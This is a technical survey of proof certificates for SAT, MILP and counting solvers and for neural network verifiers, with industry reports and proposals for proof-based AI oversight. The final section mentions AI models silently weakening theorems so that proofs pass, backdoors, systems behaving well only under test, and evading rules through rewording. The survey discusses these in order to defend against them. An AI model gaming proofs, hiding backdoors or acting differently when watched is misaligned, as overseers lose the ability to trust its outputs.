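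VNN-COMP doesn't require certificates, and neither Marabou nor Picid entered in 2026. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs for unsat answers as a longer-term goal. This requirement would change which tools can score. SobolBox, for example, could no longer earn points for unsat answers that it bases on sampling. The organisers would also have to set a time limit for checking, since checking a Picid proof for ACAS Xu takes longer on average than the competition allows for solving the query.

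## What a checked certificate does and does not guarantee

An accepted certificate proves that a particular list of constraints has no solution. An auditor usually wants to know whether a running system will behave acceptably. Inferring that from the certificate requires several assumptions that the certificate doesn't prove.

### What an auditor still has to trust

Suppose the output y of a small network sets the speed of a motor that overheats at 2.5. A checker accepts a certificate that y < 2.5 for all inputs between -1 and 1. In service, the motor overheats when x1 = 1 and x2 = -1. The fault could lie in any of four places:

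- The checker: the network computes y = f1 + 2 × f2, which reaches 4 at this input. The certificate leaves out the case in which the second neuron is active, and because of a bug the checker misses the gap.
- The translation: the network again computes f1 + 2 × f2, but the program that exported it wrote a weight of 1 instead of 2. Every step of the certificate is correct for the exported network, whose output never exceeds 2.
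- The arithmetic: the network file specifies f1 + 1.2 × f2, which is at most 2.4. The control chip stores weights to the nearest quarter, so it uses 1.25, and y reaches 2.5.
- The property: the chip runs the example network exactly, and y never exceeds 2. But engineers measured the limit of 2.5 in a cool room, and on a hot day the motor overheats at 1.8.

A verified checker rules out only faults in the checker itself. It can't detect faults elsewhere, because its input is a list of constraints and a proof, not the trained network, the chip or the motor.

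### How SAT solvers certify an unsat answer

Certificates are most mature for SAT solvers. Take these four clauses, which cannot all hold:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

A proof adds two more:

5. a. If a were false, clause 1 would force b to be true, and clause 2 would then fail.
6. The empty clause, which no assignment satisfies. Clause 5 makes a true, clause 3 then forces b to be true, and clause 4 fails.

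Both steps use the same check, reverse unit propagation. The checker assumes the new clause is false, works out the values this forces, and looks for a contradiction. Solvers learn clauses like the fifth whenever their search reaches a conflict, so they can write most of a proof by saving these clauses in order.

The DRAT format records the added clauses and the deletions of clauses that the proof no longer needs. The checker has to search the earlier clauses, of which there may be millions, for the ones that produce each contradiction. The LRAT format lists those clauses as hints, which here are "1, 2" for step 5 and "5, 3, 4" for step 6. Philipp notes that the checker then needs no search.

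Both formats also allow RAT (resolution asymmetric tautology) steps, which add clauses that don't follow from the formula but can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. These steps are safe in a proof of unsatisfiability, but they can make a count of the formula's solutions wrong.

Verified checking is fast. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016), which introduced LRAT, reports that a checker verified in the theorem prover ACL2 was almost as fast as DRAT-trim, the standard unverified checker, and sometimes faster. According to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), checking an LRAT proof from the solver CaDiCaL can now take less time than solving the formula.

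A proof that a checker's source code is correct does not rule out errors that an unverified compiler can introduce when translating it. Tan, Heule and Myreen addressed this problem in *cake_lpr* by proving their checker correct down to the machine code. Lammich's *Fast and Verified UNSAT Certificate Checking* describes another checker, verified down to a low-level compiler language, that reads the solver's proof while the solver is still writing it.

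### Competitions and very large proofs

The annual SAT Competition has for years required main-track solvers to back unsat answers with proofs. Tan, Heule and Myreen's *Verified LRAT and LPR Proof Checking with cake_lpr* proposed a two-stage process for the 2023 competition, in which DRAT-trim adds hints to the solver's proof and cake_lpr checks the result. Nobody has to trust DRAT-trim, because a wrong hint only causes cake_lpr to reject the proof.

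Mathematicians have used the same methods on much larger problems. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that any colouring of the numbers from 1 to 7,825 in red and blue contains three numbers of one colour that satisfy a² + b² = c². Their proof took up about 200 terabytes. According to *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, an earlier check had covered every SAT-related step except the simplification of the original formula. A verified checker later confirmed that simplification. Heule's 2017 proof of another colouring result, the value of the fifth Schur number, took up two petabytes and also passed a verified checker.

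Size alone therefore doesn't prevent verified checking. But these problems have short, exact statements, so mathematicians can closely examine their translation into clauses. A binarized network's formula can have millions of clauses that encode learned weights, and an auditor would need a separate argument that those clauses describe the right network.

### Integer programming

MILP solvers have a comparable format, VIPR, which Kevin Cheung, Ambros Gleixner and Daniel Steffy introduced in 2017. A VIPR certificate derives new inequalities from old ones. For example, if x and y are each 0 or 1 and 2x + 2y ≤ 3, it can prove x + y ≤ 1 in two steps:

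- halve the inequality to get x + y ≤ 1.5
- round down to x + y ≤ 1, because x + y is a whole number

Another kind of step closes a case split. If the assumptions a1 = 0 and a1 = 1 both lead to the same inequality, that inequality holds without either assumption. These rules cover the search tree and many of the cutting planes that MILP solvers use.

An exact version of SCIP can write VIPR certificates. Gurobi, which α,β-CROWN and APTPchecker both use, works in floating point and doesn't write them. It can report Farkas multipliers for a single infeasible linear program, but these don't cover Gurobi's simplifications, cutting planes and case splits. If a verifier gives Gurobi a whole MILP, any unsat answer therefore comes without a proof.

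A verifier that does its own splitting could still use a fast commercial solver and save the multipliers for each leaf. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proposes checking these multipliers as exact fractions, so that the result doesn't depend on the solver's numerical tolerances. The checking time grows in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) extends the idea to every bound the verifier derives. Both papers rely on theorems and worked examples, so they don't show how much time the exact fractions would add on a large network.

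### Why a count is harder to certify

A list of solutions proves that a formula has at least that many. An exact count also needs a proof that there are no others. There are usually too many solutions to list, so counters compile the formula into a circuit, and a certificate must show that the circuit has the same solutions as the formula.

The certificate must also show that the circuit never counts a solution twice. For example, the formula (x1 or x3) over the variables x1, x2 and x3 has four solutions in which x1 is true and four in which x3 is true. Adding these gives 8, because the two solutions in which both are true are counted twice. A correct circuit can use the branches "x1" and "not x1 and x3", which have four and two solutions, for a total of 6.

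The SAT proof formats can't simply be reused for this. *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2025) shows that RAT steps can change a count. Adding the clause (x2 or not x3) to the formula above is a valid RAT step, because any solution is still a solution after x2 is set to true, but it reduces the number of solutions from 6 to 4. An earlier certification method for the compiler D4 allowed such steps, and the paper confirms that the method could therefore accept a wrong circuit from a faulty compiler.

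The CPOG format permits only steps that preserve the set of solutions over the original variables. Its designers proved the method sound in the theorem prover Lean, and wrote a verified checker and counter there. While working on the proof, they found that one of their rules was missing conditions, which suggests that informal arguments about new proof formats are not very reliable.

The CPOG tools produced and checked full proofs for 111 of 123 formulas from a counting competition, all of which D4 could compile within 4,000 seconds. For seven more, they proved only that every solution of the circuit is a solution of the formula, which is enough to show that the count isn't too high, and for the other five they produced no proof.

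For the 111 formulas, producing and checking the proof took a median of 12.5 times as long as running D4, and up to 177 times as long. These times are for a fast checker written in C, and the verified Lean checker took about 3.5 times as long on all but the smallest problems. D4 never gave a wrong answer in thousands of runs, so here the certificates provided assurance but caught no errors.

### What randomness leaves unproved

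Approximate counters such as ApproxMC, which NPAQ uses, are harder to certify because their guarantee is probabilistic. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a one-time proof, in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL, that the algorithm has its claimed accuracy. A checker then confirms, for each run, that the counter followed the algorithm.

ApproxMC adds random XOR constraints until few solutions remain, counts those, and scales up the count to estimate the total. For each round, the certificate gives the number of constraints and two lists of solutions. The first list shows that too many solutions would remain with one constraint fewer. The second contains every remaining solution, and an unsatisfiability proof shows that there are no others. At the usual settings there are nine rounds, so the checker needs only nine unsatisfiability proofs, although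 the counter calls its SAT solver many more times.

The counter produced certificates for 1,202 formulas, nearly as many as it could count without producing them. The checker accepted 1,018 of these (85 percent) within the same time and memory limits, and ran out of time or memory on the rest. On average, checking took 4.6 times as long as counting. Tan and colleagues point out that SAT competitions typically give checkers about ten times the solvers' resources, so the checker would probably have accepted more certificates with higher limits.

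With ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, an accepted certificate shows that the estimate came from a method that errs by more than a factor of 1.8 at most 20 percent of the time. It doesn't prove that a particular estimate is accurate. The guarantee also holds only if the random bits are truly random. They come from an outside source, and the checker doesn't test whether they are random. A developer who could choose the bits might run the counter ten times and submit only the most favorable result. If each run had a 20 percent chance of a large error, there would be an 89 percent chance that at least one of the ten was badly wrong, and its certificate would still pass. An auditor should therefore supply the random bits.

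The work also uncovered mistakes that users had never reported. The solver inside ApproxMC had a bug in handling XOR constraints that routine tests with random formulas had missed. ApproxMC's random bits were slightly biased, and certain seeds made it loop forever. Part of the published accuracy proof needed the unstated condition that ε is at most 1.

Neither Bryant and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues report testing their methods on formulas from neural networks. The methods could apply to binarized networks, whose violations are solutions of a logical formula. A certificate for the volume of violations in a ReLU network would need a different format, because a volume isn't a count of true/false assignments.

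### A verified checker for Marabou's proofs

Marabou's original checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could in principle make it accept a bad proof. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a replacement in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*). The new checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved in Imandra that if it accepts a proof tree, the constraints at the root have no solution.

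The proof of soundness works upwards from the leaves:

1. At a leaf, valid Farkas multipliers rule out any solution.
2. At a split, any solution of the parent query would also solve one of its two branches, because every neuron is either active or inactive.
3. If neither branch has a solution, the parent therefore has none, and repeating this argument reaches the root.

A slip in the published description shows why machine-checked proofs are useful. The printed lemma about splits sets an upper limit of 0 on b in the active case, which would exclude a neuron with b = 1. The Imandra code correctly sets a *lower* limit of 0.

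Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on Ehlers's vehicle-collision network and on a robot controller with 32 ReLU neurons. They used only proofs smaller than 5 megabytes, and both checkers accepted all of them.

| Queries | Proofs | Marabou solving | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collision | 276 | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot navigation | 180 | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

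The verified checker took almost five times as long as Marabou needed to solve the queries. It took about 8,000 times as long as the C++ checker in one comparison and about 900 times as long in another. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the slowdown to exact arithmetic and the use of simple lists, which are easy to reason about but slow for data that is mostly zeros. Better data structures might therefore remove much of the slowdown.

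More seriously, the soundness proof doesn't cover bounds derived through a ReLU, such as f2 ≤ 2, derived from b2 ≤ 2 in the example network's certificate. The checker has code for these derivations, but nobody has yet proved that code correct, so Marabou ran with such derivations switched off. Desmartin and colleagues say these bounds are key to scaling to larger queries.

The theorem also takes Marabou's internal equations and bounds as given. It doesn't establish that these match the network file or the property someone meant to check, so if an exporter wrote a wrong weight, checking the certificate would not reveal it.

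### Proving the verifier's method sound

Another approach is to prove a verifier's method sound once, so that individual answers need no certificate. Avaljot Singh and colleagues did this for bound propagation in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025). A developer writes the rules for each kind of neuron in a small language, and a tool called ProveSound uses an SMT solver to check that the rules are sound for every network they could apply to.

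One example is the upper line of the triangle relaxation, f ≤ u × (b - l)/(u - l). The solver checks whether any l < 0 < u and any b between l and u make ReLU(b) larger than the right-hand side. It returns unsat, so the rule is safe for every unstable neuron. If a developer forgot to subtract l in the numerator and wrote u × b/(u - l), the solver would find a counterexample such as l = -2, u = 2 and b = 2, where the neuron outputs 2 but the faulty upper bound is 1.

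Proving that a verifier's rules are correct adds no time to each verification and works for networks of any size, whereas certificates can grow with the search. But the proof doesn't establish that a fast GPU program implements those rules correctly or rounds safely. A certificate can catch a bug in the program on a run where the bug affects the result. The two approaches work well together, particularly for tools like α,β-CROWN that combine simple bound rules with a complicated search.

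### Connecting the proof to the network that runs

Several projects from 2026 try to bring more of the process inside a theorem prover. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework in Lean that uses one definition of a network for training, running and verification. This targets translation errors, including ordinary ones such as adding a bias along the wrong axis or using a faulty mask that lets a language model see future tokens. A network with such a mistake may run without any error message, and a certificate for it can still be valid.

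George and colleagues tried the framework on 30 robustness properties of digit classifiers. Simple interval bounds in Lean proved none of them, and tighter linear bounds proved 6. An external program with a stronger method reported 13, but these count as checked only once Lean has replayed the bounds. Even the replay used the computer's ordinary floating-point numbers, which Lean's logic can't reason about, so the results still depend on an assumption about the hardware.

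The framework also includes an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic, but it is very slow. A small search for inputs that violate a controller's stability condition took 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds with the exact model, roughly 80,000 times as long. The proofs do not cover fast GPU code.

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) addresses the property instead. In its main example, a neural network steers a car along a straight road in a crosswind, using noisy readings of the car's position. The safety goal is that the car never leaves the road, but a network verifier can't check that directly because staying on the road depends on the wind and on how the car moves over time.

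They therefore split the proof in two. If p is the current reading, q the previous one and c the network's output, a solver has to prove that c + 2 × p - q stays between -1.25 and 1.25 whenever p and q are between -3.25 and 3.25. A separate proof, in a theorem prover, shows that *any* controller with this property keeps the car on the road indefinitely. Their language, Vehicle, generates the solver's query and the theorem prover's version from one specification, so nobody has to copy the inequality by hand. They completed the car proof in Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and proved a similar guarantee for a medical device in Rocq.

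Desmartin and colleagues plan to connect their checker to languages like Vehicle through a translation that is proved correct. An auditor could then rely on a guarantee such as "the car stays on the road" without trusting the solver or the translation. The auditor would still have to trust the proof's assumptions about the world, which in the car example are that the wind changes by at most 1 per time step and that the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. If a gust changes the wind by 1.5 in one step, the certificate is still valid, but the car may leave the road.

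## Reports from aviation, industry and language-model services

Aviation companies have tried verifiers on networks they built or might install, and Amazon sells a service that uses a solver to check language models' answers. Nearly all the reports come from the companies involved or from researchers working with them.

### Collins Aerospace and bearing wear

In April 2023 EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace published a joint report on formal methods, which are techniques for proving properties of a system mathematically and include neural network verification. The main example was a convolutional network that estimates the remaining useful life of bearings in aircraft equipment. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the estimate supports maintenance on the ground, so an error is less urgent than one in a flight control system.

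Collins wanted the estimate to be stable, so that a small change in the sensor readings causes only a small change in the output. It also wanted the estimate to be monotonic, so that, for example, stronger signs of wear never raise it. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) replaced these global properties with local ones around the points of a test dataset. They combined a verifier, which bounds the possible outputs, with simulations used to look for violations. They left the question of how well the local checks substitute for the global properties to future work.

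EASA's summary gives no figures for how many queries the verifier settled, but it concludes that the tools' scalability and applicability need further development. The results contributed to a larger EASA research project on approving machine learning. In *Benchmark*, Kirov and Rollini (2024) also released the network and its properties so that other teams could test their verifiers on them.

Collins had a commercial interest in a good result. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a set of Collins slides, lists "positioning Collins as a tech leader in the area" among the project's goals.

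The same slides describe a study of a collision avoidance network from Boeing. The verifier Marabou confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but found that it doesn't turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, from Imperial College London and Boeing, had earlier applied another verifier, Venus, to two Boeing systems.

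### A classifier for taxiing aircraft

Airbus recorded video on 400 flights for a project on autonomous taxiing, take-off and landing. It is using the footage to develop classifiers that could warn pilots about objects on the runway. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) used Marabou to verify a prototype classifier. They work at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Airbus, which paid for part of the research.

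The prototype has about 8,000 ReLUs and labels a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or none of these. It was right on 1,145 of 1,342 test images (85.3 percent). For those 1,145 images, the team checked whether three kinds of change could alter the label:

- noise, where each pixel changes independently by up to a given amount on a scale from 0 to 1
- brightness, where every pixel changes by the same amount
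- contrast, where every pixel's distance from a fixed grey level grows or shrinks by the same factor

Verifiers usually accept only separate limits on each input, so they can't directly express the constraint that every pixel changes by the same amount. The team therefore put an extra layer in front of the network, with one input for the size of that change.

This makes the query much easier. In the example network, suppose x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.2. If both inputs shift together by up to 0.4, b2 = x1 - x2 stays at 0.3 and the second neuron is stable. If each input can change independently by up to 0.4, b2 ranges from -0.5 to 1.1 and the neuron is unstable.

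The team also avoided many queries by reusing answers. A network that withstands noise of 0.1 also withstands 0.05, and a counterexample at 0.05 is also one at 0.1. This settled 59 percent of the noise and brightness combinations without a call to Marabou, which still ran 13,231 times. The table covers all 1,145 images for contrast, but only the 1,097 whose noise and brightness analysis finished within 80 hours for those two properties.

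| Largest change | Proved robust | Counterexample found | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness, 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast, 10% | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast, 50% | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Noise, 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise, 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |

Marabou settled every brightness query in the table, each of which has one free input. It settled only about half of the queries with noise of 0.05, which have 1,024 free inputs, even though each query could run for more than six hours.

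Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to brightness or contrast. It had to be at least as vulnerable to noise as to brightness, because adding 0.1 to every pixel is one of the changes that noise of 0.1 allows. The size of the gap is more informative. Noise of 0.05 can cause errors on at least 30 percent of the images, while a brightness change ten times as large causes errors on 13 percent. However, the noise in a counterexample is a pattern chosen to cause an error, and a camera's random noise is unlikely to match it.

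Airbus will not use this network in its products, but Elboher and colleagues say that analyses like theirs are helping to develop more robust networks. They have not yet used the proof-producing version of Marabou, which they name as a next step, so the "proved robust" column still depends on trusting the verifier.

### What aviation regulators accept

EASA treats formal verification as a promising way to show that a network meets its safety objectives, but its detailed requirements were still proposals in late 2025. That November, it proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover AI that assists people and AI that works with them as a team. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Ryan's (2026) *EASA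 Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the agency was still moving toward those domain-specific requirements in September 2026.

Industry is writing its own standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, the joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists it as under development.

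Under Cofer's 2023 outline of the standard, developers must show that a trained model is stable, robust and free of unintended behaviour. They must then show that the version on the aircraft's hardware preserves those properties. Most solver proofs don't establish this second point because they don't account for rounding.

Cofer suggested starting with networks that have a few numerical sensor inputs, even for the most critical functions, or with uses where a failure does little harm. The ACAS Xu networks have few enough inputs to qualify, but networks that process camera images have too many. Cofer expected vision networks to remain a problem wherever aviation requires the highest levels of assurance.

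The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has focused on individual applications before writing general standards. The FAA report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence. So a developer can offer a solver's proof as part of the evidence for a network, but a regulator may not accept it as sufficient.

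### Wildfire detection

The defence company Elbit Systems and the Hebrew University have worked together on an airborne system that looks for early wildfires in infrared images. One network picks out suspicious patches, and a classifier then scores each one. The system raises an alert if a patch's score exceeds a threshold.

Amir, Freund and colleagues (2022) report in *veriFIRE* that potential customers had limited interest in local robustness. These customers wanted a guarantee that if the system detects a small fire, it will also detect a stronger one in the same scene. The paper turned this into a formal property but gave no verification results.

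In a second *veriFIRE* paper, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) used α,β-CROWN to check the classifier, which has 92,481 parameters. They added a simulated fire to each of 2,011 recorded backgrounds and let its intensity rise to as much as double. The property they tested was that the score never falls below its starting value. α,β-CROWN settled every query within five minutes, proving the property for 1,134 scenes (56 percent) and refuting it for 877 (44 percent).

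The system may still raise the alert when the property fails, so the 877 failures are not a count of missed fires. A fall in score from 0.95 to 0.94, for example, counts as a failure. The check can also miss unwanted behaviour, because it compares each score only with the starting one. Scores of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7 at rising intensities would pass, although the strongest fire scores lower than the middle one.

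A distant fire covers less than one pixel, and the optics spread its light over neighbouring pixels differently in each sensor. A property closer to what firefighters need is that the classifier's score stays above the alert threshold for every position of the fire within the pixel, every plausible blur and every intensity in the operating range.

The manufacturer's blur function uses operations that verifiers don't support, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a small network to imitate it and placed that network in front of the classifier. The imitation errors they measured were below the sensor's noise, but they have not yet proved that this holds for every input.

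This kind of query has only four free inputs, but it was much harder. With four hours and a GPU for each query, α,β-CROWN proved 548, refuted 212 and timed out on 1,251 (62 percent). Counterexamples took 44 seconds on average and proofs took 2.2 hours. Refaeli and colleagues report an average of about 36 minutes over all queries, but this figure counts each time-out as zero. Counting each time-out as the full four hours raises the average to about 3.1 hours. The number of queries is also uncertain, because the description of the experiment gives 1,698 but the results add up to 2,011.

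The team examines the counterexamples to find which backgrounds or fire patterns cause failures, then adds similar training data and retrains the network. The team says verifiers must scale better before they can become part of the standard development process, because industrial networks are often larger than this one. The paper describes the networks as already deployed, but elsewhere says Elbit is considering the system for use on aircraft.

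### A verified filter around a language model

For language models, one option is to verify a small classifier that determines what happens to a message before or after the model processes it. The safeNLP benchmark represents this use. For example, if a company wants its chatbot to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks, a classifier could detect the question and trigger a fixed reply in place of the language model's answer, which might falsely claim to be human.

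The safeNLP classifiers have 128 hidden neurons, which makes them small enough for α,β-CROWN to settle every query. Isac and colleagues have produced checked proofs for some of these queries, so this is one of the few language applications where an auditor could already ask for a certificate.

But most of the verifiers' answers were counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues use the answers to rank verifiers, not to approve a chatbot. The proofs also leave out the much larger model that computes the embeddings, so the filter could still miss an unusual rewording. The language model would then answer freely, and no proof covers its output.

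### Checking answers against written rules

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, released in August 2025 as part of its Bedrock service, use a solver to check whether an individual answer from a language model follows from a company's written rules. The solver doesn't use the model's weights, so the size of the model doesn't matter.

Take a shop whose policy says that customers can return an item within 30 days if they haven't opened it. The check has three stages:

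1. A language model turns the policy into variables and rules, and a person can review and edit them. Here the variables are the number of days since purchase, whether the customer opened the item, and whether the shop will accept the return. The rule is: returnable exactly when days ≤ 30 and not opened.
2. When a customer asks a question, language models translate the question and the chatbot's answer into the same variables. "I bought a kettle 12 days ago, can I return it?" becomes days = 12, and the answer "Yes" becomes the claim that the kettle is returnable.
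3. A solver looks for a case in which the rules and the customer's facts hold but the claim is false. If there is none, the answer is valid. If the claim is false in every possible case, the answer is invalid.

In this example the claim is true if the kettle is unopened and false otherwise, so the solver can't confirm the plain "Yes", but "Yes, if you haven't opened it" would be valid. The service can report the missing condition, and the chatbot can use it to correct its answer.

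The logic in the third stage is reliable, but the translations may not be. In the rule above, "if" is translated as "exactly when", which goes slightly beyond the shop's wording. A customer who writes "about a month ago" could have bought the kettle 29 or 33 days earlier. If a policy has separate variables for "opened" and "used", the translator may choose the wrong one. If the chatbot adds that return shipping is free, the solver can't check this unless the policy has a variable for it.

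The service translates a text several times and compares the results to catch such errors. Disagreement suggests a mistake, but agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems, because the translators' errors may not be independent. If three translators each made the same mistake 5 percent of the time independently, all three would make it in about 1 text out of 8,000. If the wording misleads all of them in the same way, they could agree on the mistake in 1 text out of 20. A certificate for the solver's answer wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it would prove a conclusion about the wrong formula.

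Amazon advertised "up to 99%" verification accuracy when it released the service. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, Sam Bayless and colleagues at Amazon (2025) report soundness above 99 percent on their benchmarks, meaning the method almost never declared an invalid statement valid. Both figures come from the company that sells the service. High soundness is easier to reach if the method approves few answers, so a buyer also needs to know how many correct answers it fails to approve. The best test for a buyer would use its own policy and its customers' real questions, with people who know the policy judging the answers.

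### Workflow and harm

The aviation and wildfire reports are good evidence that engineers can fit verifiers into their work. The engineers turned requirements into queries, got definite answers to a useful share of them, and used the counterexamples to improve later networks. A benchmark can't show this much, because in these projects someone had to decide which properties mattered. The wildfire team, for example, learned from potential customers that the field's usual property was not the one they needed.

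None of these reports measures how often verification prevents harm. The 212 blur counterexamples are conditions in which the classifier could miss a fire. How many missed fires verification would prevent depends on how often those conditions occur, whether ordinary testing would have found the same weakness, and whether retraining removed it without creating another.

It would take a very long time to learn from accident records whether verification makes aircraft safer. If faults in a network caused one accident in 10 million flights and verification halved that rate, we would expect about 15 accidents in 300 million flights with verification and 30 in another 300 million without it. A language-model service handles far more cases, so its operator could make such a comparison much sooner, for example by having people review a random sample of answers with and without the solver check.

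Companies also have little reason to publish a trial that failed, so these reports probably overstate how well a typical attempt goes.

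## Proposals to base AI oversight on checkable proofs

Developers usually support claims about an AI system's safety with tests. Some researchers want them to supply proofs instead, at least for the most powerful systems, so that overseers only have to run a small checker.

### An untrusted AI as the prover

A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. Finding a valid proof can therefore take an enormous search, but checking one is quick. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) give the example of a 300-line Python checker for the formal language Metamath. It can check any proof in standard mathematics, in time proportional to the proof's length.

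An overseer with such a checker can let an untrusted AI system search for the proof. A correct checker will reject any supposed proof of a false statement, even one from a very capable and deceptive system. In Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, people decide what a program must do, AI systems write the program and the proof that it does this, and no AI system writes the checker. Secure hardware would run a program only if the checker had accepted its proof.

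One proposal gives the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a virus. The group would face a check at every stage: the design software would release only designs that came with a proof of safety, and the DNA synthesis machines and the group's drones would require a proof before operating.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proofs can guarantee control of AI systems more intelligent than people. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a capable adversary may find it. This is right for a fully described finite machine, but the shortest proof that a network is safe might have to list every possible input, which could make it too long to write down.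 Failing to find a proof therefore isn't evidence that the network is unsafe.

AI systems can already write useful proofs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code wrote a 7,800-line proof about part of a compiler in about four days. A comparable proof had taken one of the compiler's developers several months to write by hand.

The same essay warns that models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. Suppose an overseer wants a program that sorts lists. The theorem should state that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. If an AI system drops the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the theorem, and the checker accepts the proof. Overseers should settle the theorem before the proof search starts and confirm that the finished proof is for that exact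 theorem.

The same arrangement could apply to neural network verifiers. For instance, an AI system wrote the verifier Vibecheck. If Vibecheck produced certificates, its users wouldn't need to trust its code.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of proposals. Their co-authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Clark Barrett, one of the developers of Reluplex. A "guaranteed safe" system has three parts besides the AI itself:

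- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or limits the probability that it doesn't

The proof about a car in a crosswind is a small example. Its world model describes the car's motion and the limits on wind and sensor error, its specification is that the car stays on the road, and its verifier combines a solver with a theorem prover. Most solver queries have no world model. For example, a query may relate a picture to a label without covering what happens when the label is wrong.

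Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part of their proposal. On their scale for verifiers, level 0 gives no quantitative guarantee, the middle levels use various kinds of testing, level 9 gives a sound limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 gives a proof short enough for people to read. A sound proof of local robustness reaches level 9, but its specification reaches only about level 3 of 7 on the scale for specifications, which covers limited properties that are fairly easy to write formally.

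Supporters of these proposals argue that testing can't provide enough confidence for the most dangerous systems. A developer could hide a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. An AI system might also recognise features that occur only in tests and behave well only when it sees them. A proof that covers all inputs holds whether or not the system can tell a test from real use.

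### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through a £59 million programme, led first by David Dalrymple and now by Nora Ammann. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's actions.

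That plan has changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected, so it made less sense to pay a team to build specialised ones. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work to tools that let many AI agents write and check proofs, according to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026. Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

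The first applications will be in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a funding call open until 1 July 2026 sought teams to build and verify security-critical components and other teams to attack them. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

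The new aim is more realistic because a firewall is ordinary software and engineers can write down its rules. A verified firewall can stop an AI system from breaking into a power station through the connection it guards, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the AI system's behaviour elsewhere.

### Defining harm and honesty

Nobody has a formula over a language model's inputs and outputs that expresses "honest" or "harmless". For example, whether "the pharmacy is open" is true depends on the pharmacy and the time of day, and whether it is a lie depends on what the model internally represents as true.

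Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. One possible definition of harmful advice requires a very detailed world model, because the same medicine can cure one person and kill another. Another definition covers advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but applying it requires a reliable way to read a network's beliefs.

A specification can replace the concept of harm with a simpler rule, such as a ban on naming certain chemicals. This may work until a system has a strong incentive to get around the rule, for example by describing a chemical without naming it. A specification can also use a trained classifier to recognise harmful text. The proof then covers only what the classifier labels harmful, so it inherits the classifier's mistakes.

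Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal account of what the system should do. This is only partly convincing, because a human reviewer can judge one answer at a time without defining harm, and developers can train a model on thousands of such judgments. A proof, however, needs a definition of harm, written in advance, that covers every answer the model could give.

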